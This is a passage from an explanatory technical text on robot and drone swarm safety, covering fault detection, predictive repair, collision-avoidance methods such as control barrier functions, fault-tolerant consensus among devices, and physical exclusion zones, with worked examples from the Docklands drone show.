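Comparing robots with one another avoids some false alarms. If the whole swarm drives onto soft ground, every robot uses more power and none stands out. For the same reason, the method can miss a fault that affects all robots equally. It also needs at least five robots to work reliably, and it relies on each robot to report its data accurately, which a faulty one may not do.

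Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when checks are frequent. If ten robots are each checked every 50 seconds, an eight-hour shift includes 5,760 checks. One false alarm per 1,000 checks would withdraw about six healthy robots per shift. If each robot failed every eight hours on average, about ten real failures would occur per shift, so most alarms would be justified. If the robots were a hundred times more reliable, there would be about one real failure every ten shifts, but still about six false alarms per shift.

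The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. A warehouse robot that drives to a repair bay unnecessarily loses a few minutes. If it shuts down where it stands instead, a working robot becomes an obstacle. A rule that stops a drone's motors would cause the fall that the check was supposed to prevent.

### Repairing robots before they fail

Most of this research deals with sudden failures, although motors and sensors often wear out gradually. O'Keeffe simulated robots that slowly lost performance as dirt built up on them. Swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots collected items in a 10-by-10-metre arena and carried them to a base.

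In one set of 15-minute runs, 20%, 40% or 60% of the robots had motors or sensors that wore out within about five minutes and were not repaired. In an open arena where every robot knew its position, ten-robot swarms with failing motors lost little except the work of the faulty robots. The healthy ones still collected 9 to 11 items each, compared with 10 when nothing failed. Failures did much more harm when the robots had to drive through corridors and form a chain back to the base to find their positions. When two robots in a swarm of ten had failing motors, the healthy ones typically collected nothing, compared with four items each without failures. In a swarm of 20 with four such robots, the healthy ones still collected five each. The extra robots helped because the chain needed a minimum number of links and the larger swarm had robots to spare.

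O'Keeffe then let every robot wear out at its own random rate and compared two responses. In the predictive response, a robot returned to the base for repair or replacement while it could still drive. In the reactive response, it shut down on the spot and a new robot set out from the base. With perfect detection, the predictive response worked best when robots turned back at roughly 60% to 80% of full condition. Robots that turned back earlier wasted time on trips, and those that turned back later worked slowly and had a harder journey back.

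The swarm never ran short of replacements, but robots that shut down became obstacles. They could block the corridors completely. In the open they formed clusters, because working robots spent longer near a stopped one while steering around it and so were more likely to shut down there too.

When the swarm had to detect the faults itself, it typically noticed worn motors at 63% of full condition and worn sensors at 52%. Returning beat shutting down by between 64% and 950% in ten of the eleven combinations of swarm size, arena and navigation method that produced a result. The exception was a swarm of five robots that had to form a chain in the open, because five were too few to keep the chain going. The margins in the other ten overstate the advantage of returning, because the detector raised the alarm too early for shutting down to work well. In those ten cases, returning performed between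 16% worse and 50% better than perfectly timed shutdowns.

An earlier simulation gives a better idea of the drawbacks. In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) had five simulated robots dig a tunnel. Without maintenance trips, nine robots ran out of battery across ten runs, and with the trips none did. But the swarm used almost twice as much power as it would have without any wear. It also detected worn digging tools late, because the robots spent little time digging and so collected few readings. The same problem could arise with a drone's parachute, which may go unused until an emergency. O'Keeffe and Millard suggest regular self-tests for parts that a robot seldom uses.

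Both studies used only simulations with invented rates of wear, and in the tunnel simulation a repair took five seconds. Predicting failures may still matter more for drones than for ground robots, because a drone that flies home before its worn motor fails does not fall on anyone, whereas a spare that replaces a fallen drone only saves the task. Prediction does not help when a propeller breaks without warning.

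### Replacing the leader

A group that depends on one leader is vulnerable if that leader fails. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that choose a leader among themselves and replace it when it fails. Every robot starts as the leader of a group of one, with a plan of the formation to build. When two groups meet, they merge under one of their leaders. The leader gives each robot directly below it a part of the plan to fill, and these robots recruit others in turn. The robots end up connected like a family tree, with sensor data travelling up and movement orders travelling down. Each robot communicates only with its direct neighbours in the tree.

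If a robot in the middle of the tree fails, another moves into its place and the branches rearrange themselves. If the leader fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same plan and goals.

The researchers tried this with real drones and wheeled robots, in groups of up to 12. In some trials they made one robot fail by remote control, sometimes the leader, and then put a new robot in the arena, which the group recruited. In five other trials they made robots fail without replacing them. When a wheeled robot failed, the rest stayed connected and finished the mission. When a drone failed, some of the wheeled robots below it in the tree lost contact, and the others went on without them.

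The researchers tested the heaviest losses only in simulation. They ran a swarm of 65 robots 50 times with a one-third chance that each robot would fail and 50 times with a two-thirds chance, so the swarm lost on average about 22 or 43 robots. In every run, the robots that still worked and weren't stuck formed a new tree and carried on. The researchers also simulated losing all communication, or all vision, for up to 30 seconds. The swarm recovered each time and left at most three robots behind.

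These results are impressive next to the forty-robot limit in Bjerknes and Winfield's model, but the two swarms faced different kinds of failure. In Zhu and colleagues' trials, failed robots shut down, and the real drones landed as soon as they failed. None of the trials, real or simulated, included a robot that stopped moving but kept sending commands, the kind of fault that held the e-pucks in place. Size was a problem here too. All simulated groups of up to 125 robots formed their tree in the time allowed, but about 20% of the attempts with 220 to 250 robots did not finish in time.

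### Replacing drones in a light show

A failed drone in a light show leaves a dark spot in the picture, and on its way down it can hit others. Park and colleagues therefore move the working drones out of the way before they replace the failed ones. Their method has five steps:

1. A neural network predicts where each failed drone will go, based on its movements just before the failure. It does not know whether the drone is falling, landing or flying back to the launch site.
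2. The system runs the prediction many times. It divides the airspace into small cubes and counts how often a failed drone passes through each cube at each moment. If 20 out of 1,000 predicted paths cross a cube at a certain moment, the risk there is 2%.
3. Drones in the danger zone fly to a safe area along the path with the lowest estimated risk of a collision, and drones outside it stay out.
4. They hover there with their lights off until every failed drone has landed or left the airspace.
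5. Unlit drones near the gaps fly into them, switch on their lights and follow the missing drones' paths for the rest of the show.

The system estimates the risk along a path by multiplying the chances that each cube is free. A path through cubes with risks of 1%, 2% and 5% is clear with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92%. The calculation treats the cubes as independent, although a falling drone that passes through one cube will probably also pass through the one below it.

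Park and colleagues trained the network on simulated falls, after adjusting the simulator to match real drones. In their 2026 paper, they write that the method did better than simpler strategies in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures and describe no test in flight, so there is little evidence for their proposal so far.

The method also needs a working link to the drones and enough position accuracy to steer hundreds of them along new paths at short notice. Radio jamming, which operators have blamed for some mass failures, could disrupt both just when the drones need to evacuate. The score that the system maximises counts only collisions between drones. By preventing a chain of collisions, the system may reduce the number of drones that fall, but it doesn't steer failed drones away from people or check whether anyone is standing below the safe area.

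## Keeping devices apart and agreeing on shared data

Spare parts and spare drones don't stop two working drones from flying into each other. To prevent these collisions, operators can plan paths that never meet, let the devices dodge each other, or add software that overrides any command that would bring two devices too close.

| Method | What each device needs in flight | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
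| Paths timed in advance | Its own position and the correct time | A delay, a position error or an unexpected object |
| Reciprocal avoidance, in which each device takes part of the evasive turn | The positions and speeds of its neighbours | A neighbour that flies straight on or suddenly changes course |
| Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety margin may shrink | Positions, speeds and braking limits | Wrong data, slow reactions or a crowd that leaves no permitted motion |

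Every method relies on data, and a faulty device may send the others false values. A group that shares data such as clock times therefore needs a way to agree on that data even when some members send false values.

### Paths timed in advance

The light-show drones at Docklands stayed apart by following timed waypoints. Songyuan Zhang, a researcher quoted by MIT (2025), said that drones in such shows "essentially close their eyes and follow the plan".

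The planning software has to keep every pair of drones apart at every moment. N drones form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 drones form 124,750. Checking a ten-minute show at ten moments per second takes about 750 million comparisons, but a computer can finish them before take-off.

A short delay can still use up the gap between drones. At 3 m/s, a drone running half a second late is 1.5 metres behind its planned position, which is the entire distance between neighbouring drones at Docklands.

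Timing can also separate devices that need the same spot. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that let three drones share one charging station. If two of them would arrive too close together, the scheduler calls one back earlier. It then checks that each drone has enough energy to continue its mission.

### Sharing the evasive turn

In reciprocal avoidance, each drone measures the positions and velocities of its neighbours many times a second. It works out which of its own possible velocities would lead to a collision within the next few seconds if the neighbours flew straight on, and chooses one that wouldn't. When two drones are on a collision course, each makes only half of the evasive turn. If both made the whole turn, they would find their original courses clear, turn back and face each other again.

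Two drones flying head-on at 3 m/s each from 20 metres apart would meet in 3.3 seconds. To pass with 1.5 metres between them, each has to move 0.75 metres sideways in that time, which requires a sideways speed of only 0.225 m/s. If a fault keeps one flying straight, they pass 0.75 metres apart unless the other notices in time and turns further.

In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) point out that such methods need little computing but assume that neighbours keep a constant velocity and that a robot can change its own velocity instantly. Some later versions allow for limited acceleration, but predicting a neighbour's course remains difficult. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) simulated a different type of controller that also assumed constant velocities. Its success rate fell sharply as they added agents, because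 the neighbours didn't move as predicted.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a constraint in software, not a physical barrier, and it can't keep a drone from falling once the motors have stopped.

Engineers first define a safety margin h, a number that they calculate from the devices' positions and speeds. It is positive while the devices have room to spare and zero at the limit of safety. The software then permits only motions that satisfy

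dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and rises as h rises. The condition therefore allows a large margin to shrink faster than a small one, and prevents any further shrinking at zero. If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. The margin after t seconds is then at least its starting value times e^(−γt).

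The distance between two drones is a poor margin on its own, because fast drones can be well apart and already unable to stop. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt instead compare the closing speed from which two robots could still stop with their actual closing speed:

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − v

In this formula, a₁ and a₂ are the maximum braking decelerations of the two robots, d is the distance between them, D is the minimum spacing, and v is the closing speed.

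### A braking example

Suppose that two drones approach each other at a combined 6 m/s and that each can brake at 4 m/s². Together they reduce the closing speed by 8 m/s every second, so they need 0.75 seconds to stop approaching. In that time they use up

6² / (2 × 8) = 36 / 16 = 2.25 metres

beyond their minimum spacing. At exactly this distance h is zero. With α(h) = γh and γ = 1 per second, the condition has these effects on drones that close at 6 m/s and share the braking equally:

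| Distance beyond the minimum spacing | Margin h | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 6 m/s | No braking |
| 4 m | 2 m/s | Each drone brakes at 2 m/s² or more |
| 2.25 m | 0 | Each drone brakes at its full 4 m/s² |

Braking starts at about 7 metres. If the designer raises γ to 10, it starts at about 2.8 metres, which interrupts the planned flight later but allows less room for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues varied a similar constant in simulation. Fewer agents reached their goals at 0.01 and more collided at 100, but the choice made little difference between 0.1 and 10.

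Once the software knows the limit, it looks for the smallest change to the plan that respects it. If û is the planned acceleration and u the one that the drone carries out, the controller chooses the permitted u that makes

‖u − û‖²

as small as possible. At 4 metres, for example, the plan may tell a drone to speed up towards its neighbour at 1 m/s² and to accelerate sideways at 0.5 m/s². The controller replaces the first part with braking at 2 m/s² and leaves the sideways part as it was. If the plan already satisfies the condition, the controller changes nothing. Each additional neighbour adds one more limit of the same kind, and a computer can solve the resulting problem in milliseconds.

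The figure of 2.25 metres assumes perfect data and instant reactions. A fuller estimate of the distance needed beyond the minimum spacing is

vτ + v² / (2(a₁ + a₂)) + 2e

where τ is the delay before braking starts and e is the largest position error of each drone. In 0.2 seconds the two drones come 1.2 metres closer, which raises the total to 3.45 metres. If each drone may also be 0.3 metres from where its software places it, they need 4.05 metres.

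Speed and cooperation matter even more. Doubling the closing speed from 6 m/s to 12 m/s quadruples the braking distance from 2.25 metres to 9 metres. If only one of the two drones brakes at a closing speed of 6 m/s, the braking distance doubles to 4.5 metres, and that drone has to end up backing away from the other.

Naveed and colleagues describe a method that allows for position error by widening the minimum spacing between drones. It also reduces the maximum spacing, because their drones had to stay close enough to communicate. If drones have to stay between 2 and 10 metres apart and their measured distance may be wrong by 1 metre, the software has to keep the measurement between 3 and 9 metres. The researchers tested this outdoors with a team of drones that followed a person. They claim only that the drones avoid collisions "with high probability", which is reasonable because the size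 of the error is itself an estimate.

### Tests with wheeled robots

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt call a full set of these constraints a safety barrier certificate. They first simulated 20 robots in a circle, each of which had to swap places with the robot opposite. Straight paths would have brought all of them together in the middle. The robots left those paths as they came close to each other, and all of them got across without a collision.

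The researchers then gave the same kind of task to eight real Khepera III robots (small wheeled machines) in a confined space. In a second trial, five of these robots drove in formation between fixed obstacles. No robots collided in either trial, although the formation lost its shape near the obstacles.

A central computer can calculate safe motions for the whole group, or each robot can calculate its own. With the central method, one round of calculation took 12 milliseconds for 20 robots and 238 milliseconds for 100. Two drones closing at 6 m/s would come 1.4 metres closer in 238 milliseconds. When each robot considered only its neighbours and its own motion, a round took 6 milliseconds in a group of 20 and 8 milliseconds in a group of 100. However, robots without central coordination had to start avoiding each other earlier and took longer to cross.

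Robots that calculate separately also need a rule for dividing the adjustment that keeps them apart. The certificates assign a larger share to the robot that can brake harder. If one robot can brake at 6 m/s² and its neighbour at 2 m/s², the first makes three-quarters of the adjustment. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) describes how robots can estimate the abilities of unfamiliar neighbours from local measurements. The researchers demonstrated the certificates on a Magellan Pro robot and three Khepera IIIs.

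*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory whose robots outside users can program over the internet. Its staff can't predict what every program will do, so the system uses the certificates to correct users' commands more than 30 times a second before the robots carry them out. In one trial, ten robots swapped places with the certificates switched on. Unlike a spare robot, this arrangement can stop a badly written program from causing a collision.

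### When no permitted motion exists

Each neighbour rules out some motions, and in a crowd the neighbours may together rule out all of them. If a robot on the left closes in fast enough, the condition may require the robot in the middle to accelerate to the right at 1 m/s² or more. If another robot closes in from the right at the same time, the condition may also require the same acceleration to the left, and no motion satisfies both requirements.

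Wang, Ames and Egerstedt have a robot brake as hard as it can when it finds no permitted motion, then wait at a standstill until one appears. This is safe only if the robots always keep enough room to stop, so the researchers use a stricter margin based on where each robot would come to rest.

The stricter margin requires extra space even when no drones are on a collision course. Suppose two drones fly side by side at 3 m/s, each able to brake at 4 m/s². They aren't approaching each other, so the ordinary margin requires only the minimum spacing. The stricter margin replaces each drone's 1.125-metre braking path with a circle of that diameter, so the drones have to fly 1.125 metres farther apart than the minimum.

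Zhang and colleagues simulated an earlier form of this braking strategy. Close to 100% of the agents avoided collisions, but few reached their goals because they kept braking. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt had proved that no collisions would occur, but their proof assumes continuous control. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the few collisions they saw happened because a simulation moves in small time steps. Real drones also receive their commands in steps, so they don't meet the proof's assumption either.

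Another approach is to prepare an escape route in advance. Naveed and colleagues describe a method called gatekeeper, in which software joins each new stretch of the mission to a backup path that ends in a safe place. The software then checks the combined path against what the sensors have observed. The drone adopts the path if it passes and otherwise continues along the last one that passed, including its safe ending. The researchers demonstrated gatekeeper with a single drone, so there were no neighbours that could move into the backup path.

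### Deadlock

Robots can also get stuck even when they could still move. Suppose two robots meet head-on. Each plans to move straight toward the other, and the smallest change that prevents a collision is to stop. Neither plan includes sideways movement, so both robots stand still indefinitely.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt call this a deadlock and break it with a traffic rule that shifts each stuck robot's planned motion slightly to the left, so the two circle each other clockwise and continue. If a robot is wedged between two neighbours, the software loosens the constraint on its left and tightens the one on its right. Random shifts would be less reliable because both robots might move to the same side.

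The rule worked in simulations, but it can't help a robot that has no permitted motion. Robots may also keep moving without making progress, which engineers call livelock. For a warehouse robot, either problem mostly causes delays. A drone uses up its battery while it hovers, so a deadlock that lasts too long forces it to land wherever it is.

### A margin learned in simulation

Engineers find it hard to write a formula for h when drones tilt to accelerate, have limited thrust and fly among many others. Zhang and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network to calculate h instead. MIT announced the peer-reviewed version of their work in January 2025.

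The method represents the agents as points in a network, with links to whatever is within sensing range. Each agent considers only those neighbours, so the same software can run in groups of different sizes. The influence of a neighbour fades to zero at the edge of the range, which keeps the margin from jumping when another agent appears. Training repeats four steps:

1. Eight simulated agents fly towards their goals among eight obstacles, using the current version of the controller.
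2. The software marks a situation as safe if no collision follows within a set number of time steps, usually 32, and as unsafe if the agent is already in a collision. It leaves the other situations unmarked.
3. The first neural network learns to give safe situations a positive h and unsafe ones a negative h, and to satisfy the condition on dh/dt.
4. A second neural network learns to imitate the smallest safe change to the planned motion, which a central program calculates during training.

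Training took about three hours on one graphics card. Each agent then needs only the second network, which takes up 1.5 megabytes.

The team tested the result in simulated groups of up to 1,024 agents. In groups of more than 1,000, over 80% of agents avoided collisions. Competing methods did worse in crowded space, but at 80%, about 200 of 1,024 drones would still hit something. Simulated agents also keep flying after a collision, while real ones may fall and hit others. In tests with more space, simpler movement and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision.

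The real tests used palm-sized Crazyflie drones, up to eight of which swapped places in the air. Six drones repeated the swap 32 times without a collision, which is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 9% per trial. Six drones also swapped places around large fixed obstacles in eight out of eight trials, and four landed on moving ground robots. A laptop calculated the commands 50 times a second, and a positioning system in the room located the drones. The trials therefore tested how well the drones avoid each other with good position data, but not whether each could do so using its own sensors and computer.

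Zhang and colleagues proved that one correct margin function can cover a group of any size, but they concede that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to verify that a trained network is such a function. The trained controller doesn't always keep agents safe, since some collided in simulation, although MIT's announcement says the method "can guarantee" safe operation. The safety condition also assumes that the other agents run the same controller, so a faulty neighbour can break it.

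Deadlock is also still a problem. Fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded. Agents using a rival method based on trial-and-error learning almost always reached theirs, but they collided more often. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which combines a newer planning method with the MIT controller, leaves obstacles out of its analysis of larger groups because the controller is known to deadlock around them.

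### Discarding extreme values

Timed paths work only if the drones agree on the time. Suppose five drones are about to turn in formation and compare how many seconds remain. Four report 9.8, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.3, and a faulty one reports 60. A drone that used the average, 20.04 seconds, would turn about ten seconds late, which at 3 m/s would put it about 30 metres off its path.

The drones can protect themselves by ignoring extreme values. In a widely used version of this method, called W-MSR, each device does the following in every round:

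1. It collects the values of its neighbours.
2. It discards the F highest of those above its own value and the F lowest of those below, where F is the number of faulty neighbours that it should tolerate. If fewer than F are above or below, it discards all of those.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own and sends out the result.

With F = 1, the drones at 10.0, 10.1 and 10.3 each discard 60 and 9.8 and average the remaining three values to get 10.13. The drone at 9.8 has no lower value to discard, so it drops only the 60 and gets 10.05. After one round, the four working drones are within 0.08 seconds of one another instead of 0.5, and further rounds bring them closer.

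The faulty drone could send a less obvious value, such as 10.2, and get through the filter. But any value that gets through lies between values from working drones, so it can't pull the result outside their range. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines success as keeping the working devices' values within a range determined by their starting values and having them converge on a single value. The devices don't have to identify the faulty one, so the method is simpler than the fault detectors that exclude failed members from a swarm.

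### How many arbitrary faults a group can tolerate

Some decisions have no useful average, such as whether to land or hold position. A device with an arbitrary fault may also send different answers to different neighbours. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that devices need a group of at least

N = 3F + 1

to be sure of agreement when F of them have arbitrary faults and the messages carry no signatures. One faulty device requires a group of four, two require seven and three require ten.

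Suppose drone A, in a group of three, orders B to land and C to hold. When B and C compare the orders they received, C has "hold" from A and a report from B that A sent "land". C can't tell whether A sent contradictory orders or B passed on the order wrongly.

A fourth drone, D, lets the working drones agree even if one of the four is faulty. B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A. If A is faulty and tells B and C to land but D to hold, each of the three has two reports for landing and one for holding, so all three land. If A is working and B is faulty, C and D each still have two correct reports against one false one.

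Two-out-of-three voting inside a device needs only three units because each sends its output directly to the voter, which doesn't have to check whether one unit sent another something different. Digital signatures also remove the 3F + 1 limit. If A signs its orders, B can't alter them without detection, and C can prove that A sent two different orders. Signatures show who sent a message, but not whether its content is true.

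The devices also need enough independent routes for their messages. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) cites a result that if removing 2F or fewer devices can split the network, some set of F faulty devices can prevent the others from agreeing on certain values, whatever method they use.

### Networks in which filtering works

Filtered averaging has a different network requirement, because each device discards some of the data it receives. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied groups in which devices have only the data their neighbours send, and used a property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of devices, at least one group contains a device that receives data from r or more devices outside its own group.

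If no working device has more than F faulty neighbours, filtered averaging succeeds in any network that is (2F + 1)-robust. To see why, take the working devices with the highest values as one group and those with the lowest as the other. In at least one group, some device receives values from at least 2F + 1 devices outside that group. If this device is in the high group, it may discard F lower values, but at least F + 1 of the outside values remain. At most F of these come from faulty devices, so at least one comes from a working device and lowers the receiving device's value. If the device is in the low group, the same argument shows that its value rises.

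The five drones in the timing example barely meet this condition if they all hear one another. Of any two separate groups of these drones, the smaller has at most two members, and each member hears at least three drones outside the group. The condition requires three when F = 1.

A network with many connections can still fail to reach agreement, and *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) constructs such cases. Suppose that ten drones form two groups of five, and each drone hears the other four in its group and one partner in the other group. The network stays connected even if any four drones drop out. If one group starts with 10 seconds until the turn and the other with 12, then with F = 1 every drone discards the only value from the other group as extreme. The two groups never agree, although all ten drones work, and at 3 m/s they turn 6 metres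 apart.

The condition can't be much weaker. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that for every F above zero, some 2F-robust network fails. If at most F devices in the whole network are faulty and each sends the same false value to all its neighbours, a milder condition, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, is both necessary and sufficient, according to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017).

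Operators may find either condition difficult to apply. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that checking the robustness of a large network takes too much computation and that the operator has to estimate F in advance. An estimate that is too low lets false values through, while one that is too high makes the devices discard so much good data that they need a denser network. When each device has only three neighbours, the theory offers no useful guarantee even for one faulty neighbour. In one such simulated network with two malicious devices, the paper's alternative did better than filtering. Each device gives some lasting weight to its own starting value, so other devices can't pull it all the way to theirs.

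### Errors that honest devices share

All these results assume that most devices start with roughly correct values. Suppose five drones hover at 60 metres. Four use barometers, and a change in air pressure makes them all read 63 metres. The fifth uses a lidar and correctly reads 60. With F = 1, each of the four discards the correct value as extreme. The fifth discards one of the four wrong values and averages the rest with its own, which moves its estimate to 62.25 metres. Further rounds bring it ever closer to 63.

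The 3F + 1 bound gives no protection either, because four of the five drones are wrong. Using different kinds of sensors helps, as it does with voting inside one device, provided enough drones carry them. A reference on the ground also helps.

A shared error can move the whole formation without making the drones collide. If every drone measures its height as 3 metres more than it is, the errors cancel when the software subtracts one height from another. The gaps between the drones stay correct, but the whole formation flies 3 metres too low. A shared satellite positioning error can likewise shift an entire show sideways. A barrier function that only keeps the drones apart would not intervene, even if the formation drifted over a crowd.

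### Staying apart and staying in contact

Filtered averaging needs a densely connected network, and devices can lose connections as they move. Naveed and colleagues describe a controller that prevents this in the same way that barrier functions prevent collisions. It defines a set of positions in which the network is robust enough and restricts the robots' movements so that they never leave it. The network must have strong r-robustness, a variant of r-robustness for groups in which several leaders supply a value that the others follow. The researchers tested the controller with eight Crazyflies. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) addresses the same task with distributed control, in networks that include malicious robots.

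A controller can in principle apply both requirements together, since each is a margin that must stay non-negative. Naveed and colleagues define safety as keeping a list of such margins non-negative, including distance from obstacles and remaining energy. Combining the two requirements is difficult because one pushes the drones apart while the other holds them together.

Suppose drones with a radio range of 15 metres fly in a long line and must each tolerate one faulty neighbour, which requires a 3-robust network. Wherever the line is divided, the last drone before the division must hear at least three drones beyond it, so neighbours can be at most 5 metres apart. In the braking example, delay and position error raised the required distance to 4.05 metres beyond the minimum spacing. With a minimum of 1 metre, the drones need 5.05 metres to brake safely, so no spacing meets both the braking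 and radio requirements. If they limit their closing speed to 5 m/s, they need only about 4.2 metres and can meet both.

Even a controller that satisfies both conditions can fail if a drone broadcasts a false position. Filtering protects a value that all the drones estimate, such as the time of a turn, but normally only the drone itself reports its position. The others can reliably avoid that drone only if they measure their distance from it with their own sensors, which the Docklands drones didn't have.

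## Fences, nets, tethers and empty space around the group

Physical barriers can protect people even when a shared position error sends a whole formation off course. In the estimate N × p × q × h, they lower h, the average number of people a falling drone injures.

The density of the crowd largely determines h. A drone 36 cm square hits a person if its centre falls within an area of roughly 0.6 square metres around them. In a crowd of two people per square metre, each falling drone hits 1.2 people on average. Where there is one person per 1,000 square metres, about one fall in 1,700 hits anybody.

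### Fences and interlocked gates

A fence around a robot floor works as long as it can withstand a collision and nobody can climb over it or reach through it. Its weak point is the gate, because people have to go in to clear spilled goods or fetch a broken robot. Engineers therefore fit the gate with an interlock, which works as follows:

1. Opening the gate operates a switch.
2. The switch triggers a safety circuit that is separate from the program directing the robots.
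3. The circuit cuts the power to the motors and the brakes engage.
4. The robots stay still until everyone has left and someone outside the fence closes the gate and presses a reset button.

The circuit can stop a robot arm bolted to the floor by disconnecting the mains. Warehouse robots carry batteries, so the stop command has to reach them by radio. A good design sends a continuous "permission to move" signal and stops every robot that no longer receives it, so the robots also stop if the transmitter fails.

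Robots also need time to stop. If T is the time from the opening of the gate until the last robot stands still, the gate should be at least

S = K × T

from the nearest point that a robot can reach. K is a person's walking speed, for which machine-safety standards commonly use 1.6 m/s. If the robots need 0.3 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to brake, S is about 2.9 metres. Where the building is too cramped for that, the gate needs a lock that opens only after the robots have stopped.

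Interlocks usually fail because people bypass or misuse them. Workers tape down a switch that interrupts them too often, or press the reset button while a colleague is still inside the fence. On a floor with hundreds of robots, a single stop halts all the work, which gives people another reason to bypass the interlock.

Electronic Design's *Are Safe Robot Swarms Possible?* (2012) describes using optical sensors instead of solid barriers to form "virtual walls" that stop the robot when somebody crosses one. The sensors detect the person directly, so they work even if the robot has lost track of its own position. However, they can't physically hold the robot back if its brakes fail.

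### Nets and tethers

A net has to absorb the energy of whatever hits it. A 1 kg drone at 20 m/s carries 200 joules. If the net moves back one metre while stopping the drone, the average force is 200 newtons, about 20 times the drone's weight. If it moves back only 10 cm, the average force is 2,000 newtons. A slack net is therefore less likely to tear, but people have to stand farther behind it.

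A net's mesh must be small enough to stop a drone, and smaller still to catch a broken propeller. Nets work well in laboratories and halls, where they can enclose the whole flying space. Outdoors they catch the wind and need masts, and a net beside the audience doesn't stop a drone that comes down from above the net. A net 120 metres high around a harbour would be impractical.

A tether limits how far a device can move from its anchor. A drone on a 50-metre line can be at most 40 metres to the side while it flies at a height of 30 metres, but if its motors stop, it can land anywhere within 50 metres of the anchor. People have to stay more than 50 metres from the anchor, with some allowance for stretch. The line can snap if a fast drone suddenly pulls it tight, and the anchor can slip.

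Tethers work poorly for swarms because they tangle. Two 50-metre lines can cross if their anchors are less than 100 metres apart. Anchoring 500 drones in a square grid with that spacing would take about five square kilometres, and the drones could no longer form a picture. Tethers make sense for a single drone or a few that work far apart.

### Water

Flying above water helps keep people out from under the drones, but it doesn't contain the drones. For this reason, the operator at Docklands stated in its manual that it preferred to hold shows above waterways, ideally ones that boats can't reach, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Boats could reach Victoria Harbour, so the harbour authority closed it for 15 minutes while vessels from the water police, Parks Victoria and a private contractor guarded the edge of the show. The operator couldn't control who walked onto the jetties,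 which extended up to 90 metres into the harbour.

The closure also limited when the crew could fly. The operator had asked for a later slot because of the wind forecast, but said the authority refused. The crew had to launch the ten-minute show at 18:30 or cancel it. An exclusion zone that other people have to clear and guard is hard to extend, which puts pressure on the crew to fly while they have it.

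### How wide the empty space has to be

An exclusion zone should be wide enough for a drone that fails at the edge of its permitted airspace to land before it reaches anyone. For a drone whose motors stop at height h, a simple estimate of the horizontal distance is

d = (v + w) × √(2h/g)

where v is the drone's horizontal speed when the motors stop, w is the wind speed and g is 9.81 m/s². The square root is the time that an object takes to fall when nothing slows it down. From 122 metres it is 5.0 seconds. A drone that flies at 6 m/s with an 8 m/s wind behind it would therefore travel 14 × 5.0 = 70 metres.

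The Docklands operator's table also requires 70 metres at that height. The wind speed of 8 m/s is the manufacturer's limit for the drone, but the 6 m/s is only the value that makes the formula match. The lower rows of the table don't fit it:

| Height | Fall time without drag | Operator's exclusion zone | Estimate at a constant 14 m/s | Estimate with drag, wind only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 m | 5.0 s | 70 m | 70 m | 70 m |
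| 91 m | 4.3 s | 54 m | 60 m | 55 m |
| 61 m | 3.5 s | 39 m | 49 m | 39 m |
| 30 m | 2.5 s | 24 m | 35 m | 24 m |

To reproduce the operator's figures, the combined speed would have to drop from 14 m/s in the top row to 9.6 m/s in the bottom one. Air resistance offers a better explanation. A falling drone stops accelerating once the drag on it equals its weight, and if that happens at a speed u, the fall lasts

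t = (u/g) × arcosh(e^(gh/u²))

With u = 16 m/s, a plausible value for a light drone with a broad body, the fall from 122 metres takes 8.8 seconds instead of 5.0. A drone drifting at the speed of an 8 m/s wind travels 70 metres in that time. The last column of the table comes from this calculation, and the results are within about 1.2 metres of the operator's figures at all seven heights in the full table.

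This doesn't prove that the operator used the same method, and the Bureau describes the table as based on the drone's maximum speed as well as the wind limit. But it does suggest that the simple formula gives the right answer at 122 metres partly by luck. The formula underestimates how long the drone takes to fall and overestimates how long it keeps its forward speed, and at that height the two errors roughly cancel.

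The difference matters most in strong wind, because a slower fall gives the wind more time to carry the drone sideways. At twice the wind limit and a height of 126 metres, the simple formula gives (6 + 16) × 5.07 = 111 metres, while the version with drag gives 144 metres. The Bureau assessed the distance in these conditions as "more than 100 m".

### The space available at Docklands

The pilot measured 62 metres from the edge of the show to a public jetty across the harbour, and set the geofence, a boundary stored in the drones' software, 8 to 15 metres outside the show. The exclusion zone starts at the geofence because a drone may fly that far before anything makes it turn back, so the zone was only 47 to 54 metres wide.

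No geofence could have solved the problem, since even one drawn along the edge of the show would have left 62 metres instead of 70. Lowering the show to 76 metres would have made it fit, because the operator's table requires only 45.9 metres at that height. The pilot instead raised the show by 8 metres, to 126, so that the drones would clear the mast of a moored boat. This broke the 120-metre limit in the operator's permission and required about 4 metres of extra space on the ground.

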